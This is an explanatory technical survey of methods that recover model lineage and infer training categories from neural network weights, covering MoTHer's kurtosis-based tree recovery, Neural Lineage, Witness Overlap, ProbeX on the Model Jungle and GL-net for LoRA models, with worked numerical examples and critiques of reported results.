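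The experiment with 1,000 networks has some weaknesses as evidence about public models. The networks were small, and their training sets were all random selections from one tidy collection, whereas people who upload models choose data for a purpose and rarely draw on the same 50 categories. The two groups also differed in more than ancestry, because the networks in the tree shared a starting point and an epoch of pre-training, while those in the forest had neither. A third group starting from identical random weights would have shown how much the pre-training contributed. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between networks that start this way, so the pre-training may have contributed a lot.

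Training data can also leave a trace in unrelated networks, despite the near-chance result for the forest. Eilertsen and colleagues could often identify a network's dataset from summary statistics of every layer, even though the networks had different random starts. Recognising which categories from a single collection a network learned is a finer distinction, and a linear classifier on raw weights can't handle differences in neuron order. One of the metanetworks designed for that problem might have done better on the forest. The experiment does show that a very simple method can succeed within a tree and fail outside it.

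Comparing models within a family tree is useful in practice because many public models belong to a few large trees. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 Hugging Face models with a declared parent and found that fewer than 20 trees contained half of them. The 196 trees with at least 100 members contained more than 70%. These figures exclude models with no declared parent, which an auditor would most want to place and which may be distributed differently.

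### Long training and several stages

Displacements tend to grow with longer fine-tuning. In the example with base matrices of norm 30, suppose the displacements are orthogonal to each other and to the base weights. With displacements of norm 1, unrelated models are 30 times as far apart as siblings. At norm 10 the ratio is about 3, and at norm 30 it is 1.4. Related models therefore become harder to recognise by distance as displacements grow, especially if some models move much further than others.

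The base weights still cancel between siblings, however large the displacements become. But long training may make the displacements produced by similar data less similar, because after the first step each model computes its gradients at a different point, and the effects of chance accumulate. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size. They leave open whether it holds for long training or for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight and are standard for large models.

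The available experiments do not show how much training is too much. The image classifiers in the Model Jungle were fine-tuned for only two to nine epochs. Neyshabur and colleagues trained for much longer, 100 epochs on photographs, clip art and sketches and 200 on X-rays, and their fine-tuned networks still had no barriers between them. This is reassuring about ordinary fine-tuning on a modest dataset, but neither case resembles a company continuing to train a base model on a dataset as large as the original.

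Training in several stages causes a different problem. If someone fine-tunes a base model and someone else fine-tunes the result, the final weights are

$$
W = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2.
$$

Suppose the first stage of fine-tuning changes the weights by a displacement of norm 5 and the second by one of norm 1. Two models with the same intermediate parent differ by at most 2, because the base weights W₀ and the first-stage displacement Δ₁ both cancel. Two models with different intermediate parents still share W₀, but if their first-stage displacements are orthogonal, those displacements alone contribute a distance of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. For an auditor who wants to know what data the last stage used, the first stage is nuisance variation, much as the base weights are for models from different trees. An auditor who wants to know about all the fine-tuning data needs the information in the first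 stage too.

The auditor could treat each intermediate model as the root of a smaller tree and train a classifier for each tree. But a small tree may contain too few models with known training data, and model cards often omit the intermediate parent. The Model Jungle does not test this problem well. Its image-generating models come from several versions of Stable Diffusion, but they use LoRA, and the metanetworks receive only the product BA, which does not include the base model's weights.

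## Recovering the family tree of a set of models, 2024

Sorting models into trees shows which base model each one came from, but not which model in the tree it was directly trained from. A licence dispute may depend on that direct parent. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tried to recover the whole tree from the weights, including which models are parent and child and which of each pair is the parent. Their method, MoTHer, needs neither training examples nor data to run through the models.

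### Grouping models and measuring distance

MoTHer starts with models that share an architecture and groups them by the distance between their weights. It uses hierarchical clustering, which treats each model as its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until there are as many groups as trees, a number the user has to supply. The clustering made no mistakes on the main test collections, and the researchers say it needed the weights of only one layer.

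Within each group, the distance between two models u and v is the average over their L layers:

$$
d(u,v)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert u_l-v_l\rVert .
$$

In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent–child links separating two models. To see why in a simplified case, suppose every round of fine-tuning moves the weights by 1, in a direction orthogonal to all the others. A model is then at distance 1 from its parent and √2 ≈ 1.41 from its siblings and its grandparent, so the shortest distances are between parents and children.

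Two networks fine-tuned from the same parent can be closer to each other than to that parent, as in the chest X-ray experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues. Linking the closest models there would have wrongly identified one sibling as the other's parent.

For models fine-tuned with LoRA, MoTHer computes the rank of the difference between two models' weights in each layer and uses the largest rank as the distance. A model fine-tuned with LoRA of rank 8 differs from its parent by a matrix of rank at most 8 in each layer. If its sibling used rank 16, the two siblings can differ by a matrix of rank up to 24. MoTHer computes each rank by counting the singular values (the strengths of a matrix's independent components) that exceed a small threshold. Unlike the ordinary distance, the rank does not depend on how far training moved the weights.

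### Kurtosis as a sign of direction

The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so it cannot show which model came first. For that, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen looked for a number that changes steadily in one direction during training, and settled on kurtosis. The kurtosis of a layer's weights w, with mean μ, is

$$
k=\frac{E\big[(w-\mu)^4\big]}{\big(E\big[(w-\mu)^2\big]\big)^2},
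$$

where E stands for the average over all weights in the layer. Raising deviations to the fourth power gives extreme values a lot of influence. Take eight weights, four equal to 1 and four equal to −1. Their mean is 0, and the average square and average fourth power are both 1, so the kurtosis is 1. Now take six zeros, one 2 and one −2. The mean is still 0 and the average square is still 1, but the average fourth power is 32/8 = 4, so the kurtosis is 4. MoTHer adds up the kurtosis of the layers to get one score per model.

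The researchers found that this kurtosis score rises almost steadily during what they call generalisation (training on broad data, usually pre-training) and falls during specialisation (training on a narrower task, usually fine-tuning). A parent should therefore have a higher score than a model specialised from it.

They suggest, only as an intuition, that broad data pushes weights towards more varied values, including outliers, while a narrow task needs less variety. Part of the fall may have a simpler cause. Adding independent, normally distributed noise to any set of numbers pulls its kurtosis towards 3, the value for a normal distribution. If the weights have kurtosis 6 and the noise has a tenth of their standard deviation, the kurtosis of the sum is 3 + 3/1.01² ≈ 5.94. Displacements are not pure noise, but to the extent that they behave like it, fine-tuning would raise the kurtosis of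 any layer that starts below 3.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen also tried variance, skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and entropy, but only kurtosis changed consistently across the five base models they tested. They also fine-tuned ViT models on CIFAR-100 at nine learning rates (which set the size of each training step). At the seven rates where training succeeded, kurtosis fell steadily, then became noisy once the model stopped improving. It did not fall steadily at the two highest rates, 0.005 and 0.01, where accuracy stayed below 20%. A badly trained model may therefore be misplaced in the tree.

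### Choosing the cheapest tree

MoTHer combines distance and direction into a cost for every possible link. The cost of making model i the parent of model j is their distance, plus a penalty λ if the kurtosis points the other way:

$$
M_{ij}=d(i,j)+\lambda\,K_{ij},\qquad K_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k(i)<k(j)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

This version is for specialisation. For generalisation, where kurtosis rises, the method swaps the zeros and ones. The penalty is 0.3 times the average entry of the distance matrix.

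Suppose three related models have distances of 1.0 between A and B, 1.1 between B and C, and 2.0 between A and C. Their kurtosis scores are 6 for A, 5 for B and 4.5 for C. The distance matrix has nine entries, with each distance appearing twice and zeros on the diagonal, so they add up to 8.2. The penalty is 0.3 × 8.2/9 ≈ 0.27, which gives these costs:

| Parent | Child A | Child B | Child C |
|---|---|---|---|
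| A | – | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.27 | – | 1.10 |
| C | 2.27 | 1.37 | – |

MoTHer looks for the minimum directed spanning tree, which has one root, gives every other model exactly one parent, contains no loops, and has the lowest total score. Choosing the lowest-scoring parent for each model separately would not work, because A's is B and B's is A, so each would be the other's parent. The Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the tree by treating each loop as a single model, solving the smaller problem that remains, and then removing one link from the loop so that the total score stays as low as possible.

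Here the answer is A → B → C, whose links add up to 1.00 + 1.10 = 2.10. With B as the root and A and C as its children, the total is 1.27 + 1.10 = 2.37. With C as the root, the chain totals about 2.65, and with A as the parent of both B and C, the total is 3.00.

For a given set of links, the distances add up to the same total whichever model is the root, so even a tiny penalty is enough to determine the root. This probably explains why the researchers saw almost no change when they replaced the 0.3 with other values between 0 and 5. It also makes errors in kurtosis matter a lot. If B's score were 6.5 instead of 5, the distances plus the penalty would total 2.10 with B as the root and 2.37 with A as the root, so MoTHer would select the wrong root however small the penalty.

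### Tests on trees with known answers

To test the method, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen built a collection of over 500 models. The main part is four sets of 105 ViT models. Each set has five trees, each starting from a different public base model. Every base model has four children, and each child has four of its own, all fine-tuned on datasets from a benchmark of varied image tasks. A link counts as correct only if it joins the right two models in the right direction, and guessing would get about 5% of links right.

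| Test set | Models | Share of links correct |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, varying rank | 105 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, fixed rank | 105 | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 0.94 |
| Mixed LoRA and full fine-tuning | 105 | 0.83 or 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, three levels | 21 | 1.00 |
| ViT, five levels | 121 | 0.79 |

The paper's table gives a score of 0.83 for the mixed set, but its text gives 0.9. The higher figure seems more likely because the table also lists 0.9 for each of the five trees, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 0.83. On the LoRA models of varying rank, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.78 when the researchers used the ordinary distance instead of the rank. In the fully fine-tuned set, all the errors were in two trees and came from the kurtosis score.

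The score of 0.79 for the five-level tree is good for a single link but less impressive for a whole lineage. A model at the bottom is four links from the root, so if errors were independent, the method would get all four right only 0.79⁴ ≈ 39% of the time.

MoTHer also worked well on compressed models. It scored 0.89 on another 105 models trained for these tests. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, lowered the score to 0.85 when it removed 90% of the weights and to 0.68 when it removed 99%. Storing about half the models at lower numerical precision reduced the score by less than 0.01. These are ordinary forms of compression, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work on a model deliberately altered to hide its origin.

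Only one test used models that other people had made and released. It covered versions 1.1 to 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose model cards describe how the versions are related. MoTHer recovered three of the four links, but it made version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. The distances between models caused this error, and the direction of the link was consistent with the order of release. The result is encouraging, but four links are too few to be strong evidence about public models.

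MoTHer did much worse in an independent test. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, ran it on sets of ten pre-trained ViT models with twelve descendants each. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted links that are right with the share of true links found. F1 was 0.82 when the descendants were successive checkpoints from one fine-tuning run, but between 0.07 and 0.10 when they differed in random seed, learning rate or output layers, and 0 when they differed in optimiser. Accuracy stayed near 99% throughout, but almost all pairs of models have no link between them, so predicting no links at all would have scored about 99.3%.

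One likely cause is that siblings in this collection moved very different distances from their pre-trained parent. The average distance was 448 for models trained with the optimiser AdamW and only 3.2 for those trained with SGD. If the displacements were orthogonal, an AdamW model would be 448.00 from its parent and 448.01 from an SGD sibling. Even a cosine of 0.004 between the two displacements would make the sibling closer than the parent.

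The scoring may also have exaggerated the failure. Falk and colleagues had only two optimisers and two seeds to vary, so they included checkpoints from different epochs to reach twelve descendants. If they counted all of these as direct children of the pre-trained model, MoTHer would have lost points for linking each checkpoint to the one before it, which is arguably the better answer. The scores for seed, learning rate and output layers equal about one correct link per tree, roughly what this way of scoring would produce.

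Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen had not found this problem in a small test of three ViT models fine-tuned in the same way with different seeds. Each model was closer to the parent than to the other two. Whether MoTHer works on near-identical siblings therefore seems to depend on how they were trained, which an auditor may not know.

### What an auditor would need to know first

MoTHer needs no labelled trees, but the user has to say whether each model's training was generalisation or specialisation, because the kurtosis rule reverses between them. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen consider this reasonable, since people usually know whether a model is a general base model or a specialised one.

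The choice is less obvious for Stable Diffusion, where each later version continues the training of an earlier one. Many people would call this fine-tuning, but the researchers labelled it generalisation because the later versions are better general-purpose models. With the other label, the kurtosis rule would have tended to put the newest models at the top of the tree. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest either inferring the stage from the weights or finding an indicator of direction that does not depend on the stage.

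The number of trees in a public hub is also unknown. Guessing too low would force unrelated models into one tree, and guessing too high would split a real family. An auditor could instead join only models within some maximum distance of each other, but no single maximum suits every family.

MoTHer also assumes that every model except the root has exactly one parent, and that this parent is in the set. If the uploader deleted the parent or never published it, the spanning tree still assigns the child to some other model in its group. The output cannot mark that link as less trustworthy, so an auditor should treat the tree as a hypothesis about the models supplied.

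### Choosing a parent with the help of sample data

Yu and Wang (2024) had already studied a narrower problem in *Neural Lineage*. Their methods take one child model and a list of candidate parents, and choose the candidate that the child was fine-tuned from. The user has to know which models are candidate parents, so the methods don't need to work out which model is the parent and which is the child.

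Their first method asks how well each candidate's outputs, adjusted for the difference in weights, predict the child's. For a candidate with weights θ_p, a child with weights θ_c and an input x, the prediction is

$$
\bar f_p(x)=f_p(x)+\nabla_{\theta_p} f_p(x)\,(\theta_c-\theta_p).
$$

The gradient term estimates how the candidate's output would change if its weights moved to those of the child. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and outputs θ²x. The true parent has θ = 3, the child has θ = 3.1, and the input is 1. The parent's output is 9 and its gradient is 6, so the prediction is 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, close to the child's output of 9.61. For an unrelated candidate with θ = 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is 2, so the prediction is 1 + 2 × 2.1 = 5.2. In practice, the method compares activations from an early layer on up to 512 images and scales the gradient term by a factor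 tuned in advance.

The second method is a metanetwork. It receives weights and activations from the child and from each candidate, and learns from known pairs how fine-tuning changes them.

With seven ResNet-18 candidates, comparing activations directly found the right parent 92.7% of the time on average. The gradient adjustment raised this to 97.3%, and the metanetwork reached 99.3%. On small fully connected networks, the best adjusted comparison averaged 66.7%, while the metanetwork reached 98.3%. The metanetwork also identified the original ancestor after three successive rounds of fine-tuning with 97.8% accuracy. But it had trained on other children of the same candidates, so these figures do not measure how accurate it would be for parents whose children it had not trained on.

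Yu and Wang also removed one ResNet-18 parent from the list and trained the metanetwork to answer "no parent" for its children. It gave this answer correctly for more than 99% of them, which MoTHer cannot do. In one of the two experiments, though, its overall accuracy was only 82.1%. On image segmentation, where it had to choose between eight candidates fine-tuned from one base model, it was right only 37.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It is not clear why segmentation was so hard, since it was right 99.3% of the time on a similar object-detection task.

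Neural Lineage is the gradient-based method that Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen criticised for needing sample data. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) adds that the method relies on the fine-tuning datasets, which the auditor often does not know. The metanetwork can use weights alone, but is then less accurate. On small networks fine-tuned on clothing images, it scored between 57% and 89% with a single weight matrix, depending on the layer, and 98% with both weights and activations. Computing gradients also takes much more computation than subtracting weights, although Yu and Wang reduced this to one gradient calculation per comparison. MoTHer is therefore better suited to mapping a large collection, and Neural Lineage to a dispute over a few known candidates.

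### Finding the direction from a third relative

Later researchers looked for ways to tell which of two models is the parent without knowing the training stage. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule from Neural Phylogeny, Yu and Wang's 2025 follow-up, that treats the model with the smaller norm as the parent. The rule has some basis, because adding an orthogonal displacement to the base weights increases their norm. However, a displacement of norm 1 raises a norm of 30 only to √901 ≈ 30.02, and training methods that shrink the weights could reverse the difference.

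Witness Overlap uses a third model from the family, called the witness, to decide which of two models is the parent. Suppose A is the parent of both B and the witness W, and the weight changes from A to B and from A to W are orthogonal and have norm 1. The directions from A to B and W are then at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from B to A and W are 45° apart, with a cosine of 0.71, because getting from B to W involves undoing B's fine-tuning. The method chooses the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

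For a single weight matrix, this is the same as choosing whichever of A and B is closer to W, since the larger angle in a triangle is opposite the longer side. The method averages the cosines over many matrices, so the two rules can differ. The rule has a weakness when W was fine-tuned from B, because W will then usually be closer to B than to A, and the rule will make B the parent.

Li and colleagues tested the method on language models and on 20 image-generating diffusion models from five families. For the diffusion models, it got the direction of up to 90% of parent–child links right and found the base model in four of the five families. They report that it did better overall than methods that score each model separately, including MoTHer's kurtosis. Most of the families consist of a base model and models listed as fine-tuned from it, which suits the rule because the witness is then usually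 a sibling. The correct answers came from Hugging Face metadata, so mistakes by uploaders would affect the scores. The method also requires the user to identify the family first.

### Models with more than one parent

Merged models violate the assumption that each model has a single parent, and there is little evidence on merged image models. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen ran a preliminary experiment with three ViT base models: DINO, MAE and one trained on ImageNet. They averaged the weights of each pair, then fine-tuned five models from each of the three originals and three averages. Clustering separated the 30 models into the correct six groups. To find the parents of a merged group, they compared its members with the average weights of each original group. The table shows the mean cosines.

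| Merged from | ImageNet | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet and MAE | 0.847 | −0.0002 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

The two true parents had the highest cosines in every case. The third cosine was always close to 0, which supports the assumption that separately trained base models are nearly orthogonal. The parents' cosines differ, presumably because their weights have different norms. In an equal average of two orthogonal models, the one with the larger norm has the higher cosine, and the cosines for ImageNet and DINO imply a norm ratio of about five to one.

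Yu and Wang built a ViT-B model by stacking transformer layers from several public models, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Their metanetwork correctly identified the source of every layer. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that an auditor should sometimes trace layers separately instead of assigning a whole model to one parent.

Both experiments combined models that were easy to tell apart. People more often average models from the same tree, which are much more alike. With base weights of norm 30 and orthogonal displacements of norm 1, the average of two siblings has a cosine of 0.9997 with each of its parents and 0.9992 with a sibling that was not averaged. If the auditor knows the base model and subtracts its weights first, these cosines become 0.71 and 0. Work on language models uses this kind of structure. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovers the proportions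 of a merge from a sample of the weights, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) still allows each model only one parent.

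## Classifying a model from one layer with ProbeX, 2024–2025

Once an auditor has sorted models into trees, even a linear classifier on a single weight matrix can predict something about their training data, as the experiment with 1,000 small networks showed. But the models people download are much larger, and a linear classifier for them is also very large. Horwitz and colleagues designed ProbeX (Probing Experts) as a smaller replacement. It takes the weights of one hidden layer and predicts which categories the model learned from.

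### From a linear classifier to probes

To predict several categories, a linear classifier needs a separate matrix of learned numbers Cₖ for each category k, with the same shape as the layer's weight matrix W. The category's score is ⟨Cₖ, W⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, so predicting 100 categories takes about 59 million learned numbers, more than two-thirds of the number of weights in the whole of ViT-B. For a single layer of Stable Diffusion and 1,000 categories, Horwitz and colleagues put the typical count at 1.4 billion, about twice the size of Stable Diffusion itself. This dense classifier needs a lot of memory. With 59 million learned numbers, it can also easily memorise its training set, which had only 700 models per tree of image classifiers.

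The derivation of ProbeX starts by replacing the entries of the matrix W with its responses to probes. If a probe has a 1 in position l and zeros elsewhere, the response is column l of W. Using 768 such probes, one for each column, therefore recovers the whole matrix, and a suitable linear encoder for each response can reproduce any dense classifier. Probing with linear encoders can't do more than a dense classifier, because a series of linear steps is itself linear. The two are therefore equally expressive, but this step doesn't make the classifier smaller.

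The savings come from using fewer probes and giving them cheaper encoders. Suppose there are 128 learned probes, and an encoder turns each response of 768 numbers into an encoding of 128 numbers. Each encoder then has 768 × 128 entries, which makes 12.6 million for all the probes. ProbeX splits every encoder into two parts. A matrix V, which all the probes share, first reduces each response from 768 numbers to 128. A small matrix Mₗ, specific to probe l, then turns the reduced response into an encoding. ProbeX adds up the 128 encodings, and a final matrix T converts the sum into one score per category:

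$$
y=T\sum_{l=1}^{128}M_l\,V^{\top}W u_l .
$$

Training adjusts the probes and all of these matrices together. For a 768 × 768 layer and 100 categories, the count is:

| Part | Size | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probes uₗ | 128 lists of 768 | 98,304 |
| Shared matrix V | 768 × 128 | 98,304 |
| Encoders Mₗ | 128 matrices of 128 × 128 | 2,097,152 |
| Final matrix T | 100 × 128 | 12,800 |
| Total | | 2,306,560 |

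ProbeX has about 2.3 million learned numbers in this case, one twenty-fifth as many as the dense classifier. Over 90% of them are in the encoders, whose size does not depend on the layer. For one of the larger matrices in ViT-B, with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, the dense classifier grows to 236 million learned numbers, while ProbeX grows to only 2.6 million.

### What the smaller form gives up

The matrix W₁ from the toy network in the first section, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), can serve as an example. The probes u₁ = (1, 1) and u₂ = (1, 0) produce the responses (3, 2) and (1, 3). If V has a single column, (1, −1), it reduces each response to its first number minus its second, giving 1 and −2. If the encoders are M₁ = 3 and M₂ = 1, and T is 1, the score is 3·1 + 1·(−2) = 1.

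A dense classifier gives the same score with the matrix

$$
C=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-4&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \langle C,W_1\rangle = 4+6-12+3=1.
$$

Its second row is the negative of its first. This holds for any choice of probes and encoders, because V has only one column, which makes both rows multiples of the same pattern. In a dense classifier, all four entries could vary independently.

The same restriction applies to the full-size version. If U is the matrix whose columns are the 128 probes, linear ProbeX is equivalent to a dense classifier in which every category's matrix has the form

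$$
C_k = V N_k U^{\top},
$$

where Nₖ is a 128 × 128 matrix that depends on the encoders and T. In other words, all categories share the same 128 patterns down the rows and 128 patterns across the columns, and they differ only in how they combine them. Each category gets 16,384 combination weights instead of 589,824 independent entries. Mathematicians call this way of building a three-dimensional array from a smaller one a Tucker decomposition. The restriction should do little harm if fine-tuning leaves broad patterns across the matrix, but it would be a poor choice if the evidence were in a few isolated entries.

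The version that Horwitz and colleagues use is not quite linear. Between V and Mₗ they insert a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values by zero:

$$
y=T\sum_{l}M_l\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(V^{\top}W u_l\big).
$$

In the toy example, the ReLU changes the reduced responses from 1 and −2 to 1 and 0, which raises the score from 1 to 3. In a model where the second response was positive, it would count towards the score. The ReLU therefore lets the same feature affect the score in some models and not in others, which no single matrix Cₖ can do.

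In a test on Stable Diffusion models, using categories that the metanetwork had trained on, the dense classifier was right 80.1% of the time, ProbeX without the ReLU 95.3% and ProbeX with it 97.3%. Most of the improvement here came from the restricted form, presumably because it leaves less room for memorising the training models. The ReLU made much more difference when the researchers matched weights to descriptions of new categories.

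Probing a hidden layer is also sensitive to neuron order, unlike probing a whole network. Swapping the order of the toy network's two hidden neurons changes the responses to (2, 3) and (3, 1), the reduced responses to −1 and 2, and the linear score from 1 to −1. Heo and colleagues describe probing as permutation-equivariant, which is true of the responses because they change order along with the neurons. But V multiplies each position by a different number, so ProbeX's final score depends on the order. ProbeX can tolerate this only because models with a common ancestor tend to keep their neurons in the same places.

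### Assigning a model to its tree

Each tree has its own ProbeX classifier, so a new model first has to reach the right one. Horwitz and colleagues apply hierarchical clustering to the distances between models in a single layer. They choose the number of trees from the resulting dendrogram, a diagram of the distances at which groups join, and average the weights within each group to get its centre W̄ₜ. A new model goes to the tree with the nearest centre:

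$$
t(W)=\arg\min_t\,\lVert W-\bar W_t\rVert .
$$

That tree's classifier then makes the prediction. Researchers call this arrangement a mixture of experts. Here the assignment comes first and requires no labels, whereas many mixtures of experts learn the assignment rule and the classifiers together.

The assignment was always correct in their tests, but it was made easier by having few base models that were far apart, and one of the four trees had a different architecture. The rule also cannot reject a model. A ViT descended from a base model outside the collection would still be assigned to the nearest centre, and the wrong classifier would produce a full set of predictions for it. An auditor could refuse models that are unusually far from every centre, but no single cut-off suits every tree.

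### The Model Jungle

Horwitz and colleagues built the Model Jungle, a two-part collection of 14,000 models, to resemble a public hub more closely than earlier test collections did.

The first part has 4,000 image classifiers, 1,000 fine-tuned from each of four public base models: a ResNet-101, a supervised ViT, DINO and MAE. The researchers trained every weight of each model on a random 50 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. They also chose each model's training settings at random, including one of seven learning rates, one of six strengths of weight decay (which shrinks weights during training), and whether to crop or flip the images. These settings add nuisance variation, which is also common among models on public hubs.

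The second part has 10,000 LoRA versions of Stable Diffusion, each trained on five to ten images from one ImageNet category. Half of them cover 200 categories, mostly animal breeds, with 25 models per category. The other half cover all 1,000 categories, with five models each. The researchers set aside 30 categories in the first half and 150 in the second as held-out classes, meaning that the metanetwork was not trained on any models fine-tuned on those categories.

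The Model Jungle is still much tidier than a real hub. All the image classifiers use categories from one list, and each is a direct child of its base model. The Stable Diffusion tree has several levels, because the researchers fine-tuned versions 1.2 to 1.5 of the model, but each LoRA was trained on a single category. The collection also lacks the broken files, mixed training datasets and abandoned training runs found on real hubs.

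### How well it predicts training categories

For each classifier in the first part, the metanetwork makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, one for each CIFAR-100 category. Exactly 50 of the correct answers are yes, so guessing at random or always predicting yes scores 0.5. Horwitz and colleagues used 70% of the models for training, 10% for choosing the best layer and 20% for the final test.

| Method | ResNet | DINO | MAE | Supervised ViT | Average |
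|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.631 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Dense classifier | 0.713 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| ProbeX | 0.842 | 0.705 | 0.765 | 0.885 | 0.799 |

The questions are hard because each category supplies only 2% of a model's training images. If a model was trained on pictures of beavers, their effect on its weights is mixed with the effects of 49 other categories, a random learning rate and a random order of examples. Models also have many categories in common, since two random selections of 50 share 25 on average.

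StatNN performs close to chance except on ResNet, presumably because its summary statistics discard the arrangement of the weights. The dense classifier keeps the arrangement and does better. ProbeX outperforms the dense classifier on every tree, by 13.5 percentage points on average, and has 9.2 million learned parameters across the four trees, compared with the dense classifier's 282 million.

If a metanetwork with an accuracy of 0.885 wrongly includes categories as often as it wrongly omits them, its list of 50 categories for a supervised ViT contains about 44 correct ones and six wrong ones. For DINO, at 0.705, about 15 of the 50 would be wrong. The supervised ViT list would be a useful substitute for a missing model card, but the DINO list would give only a rough idea of the training categories.

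Searching for one rare subject is harder than this balanced test. Suppose ten of 1,000 models learned from pictures of birds, and the metanetwork correctly classifies 88.5% of those ten and 88.5% of the rest. It would find about nine of the ten but also flag about 114 of the other 990, so only about 7% of the flagged models would be relevant. Ranking the models by score and examining the top few might work much better, but these accuracy figures do not measure that.

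A later comparison by a different group supports the main results. Shin and colleagues ran StatNN on the same four trees and got 65.8% on ResNet and between 50.5% and 52.4% on the other three. They also ran a version of ProbeX with about four times as many parameters, which scored 89.9% on ResNet, 69.9% on DINO, 77.0% on MAE and 89.2% on the supervised ViT. Apart from the higher score on ResNet, these are within about a percentage point of the original results. The extra parameters evidently did little for the three ViT trees, so ProbeX's size probably isn't what makes DINO difficult.

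Horwitz and colleagues also tested larger versions of ProbeX on the supervised ViT tree. Increasing the number of probes, the width of V and the length of the encodings together improved accuracy up to a size of 128, after which it fell. When they varied one at a time, the number of probes made little difference up to 256, but accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. The width of V also made little difference, while longer encodings improved accuracy greatly. Adding layers to the encoders reduced accuracy, probably through overfitting.

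All of these scores depend on choosing a good layer. The researchers trained ProbeX separately on each layer and kept the one that did best on the validation models, which is fair because the test models played no part in the choice. But Heo and colleagues found that ProbeX performs close to chance on some layers, so an auditor who picked a layer arbitrarily could wrongly conclude that the weights contain no information about the training data.

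### A parallel approach for LoRA models

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, developed metanetworks for LoRA models at about the same time. They wanted to avoid multiplying out the two thin matrices B and A, because the full product is so much larger. The difficulty is that many different pairs have the same product. For a LoRA of rank r and any invertible r × r matrix R,

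$$
(BR)(R^{-1}A)=BA,
$$

so B and A can change completely without any effect on the model. Mathematicians write GL(r) for the set of all such matrices R, which is where the researchers' main method, GL-net, gets its name.

GL-net multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ, which shrinks their long sides to about 32. It then multiplies the results together:

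$$
(\Phi B)(A\Psi)=\Phi\,(BA)\,\Psi .
$$

Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves this small matrix unchanged, since R and its inverse cancel. An ordinary neural network then makes a prediction from the small matrices of all the layers. Horwitz and colleagues remark that a method like this can be viewed as probing. The formulas support this, since the columns of Ψ act as probes and Φ does the same job as the transpose of V in ProbeX. The main practical difference is that GL-net combines all the layers that LoRA changed, while ProbeX uses one.

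Putterman and colleagues compared GL-net with a neural network given each of four simpler inputs: the raw entries of B and A; the same matrices rotated to match a common template; the singular values of BA, which measure the strength of its components but not their direction; and the full product BA.

The researchers trained nearly 8,000 LoRA models for the comparison. Of these, 3,900 were versions of Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned to depict one celebrity from 21 photographs. The task was to predict five attributes of the person, such as facial hair. Another 2,046 were trained on images from ten dissimilar categories, with two models for every possible combination of categories and one image per category. The remaining 2,000 were versions of Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on science exam questions from varying subsets of 19 sources.

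| Input to the metanetwork | Celebrity attributes | Image categories | Number of categories | Text sources | Exam accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw B and A | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% | 0.107 |
| Rotated B and A | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% | 0.983 |
| Full product BA | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 0.987 |

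The raw matrices were nearly useless. Their score of 72.4% on celebrity attributes did not vary between runs, so it is probably the score for always giving the more common answer. Accounting for the interchangeable pairs fixed most of the problem. The full product did well even though the neural network reading it could be affected by reordered neurons, which again suggests that descendants of one model keep its neuron order.

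GL-net's higher score on image categories, 90.4%, came from an easier task than ProbeX's on the Model Jungle. The models GL-net examined were trained on about five categories on average, so each category supplied roughly a fifth of the training data, compared with a fiftieth in the Model Jungle. The ten possible categories were also chosen to be unlike each other, whereas CIFAR-100 includes several kinds of tree and several kinds of fish.

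The ranking reversed when the task was to predict the number of categories, with singular values far ahead of GL-net. To explain this, Putterman and colleagues calculated that if GL-net judged each category separately with 90.4% accuracy and counted the ones it found, it would get the total right 46.1% of the time, almost exactly its actual score. The singular values seem to reveal the amount of training data more directly, through how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights, but carry little information about its content. Someone who knew only the total could guess that all ten categories were present if it was above five and none if it was below, and would be right about each category roughly 62% of the time, close to the 65.6% that the singular values scored.

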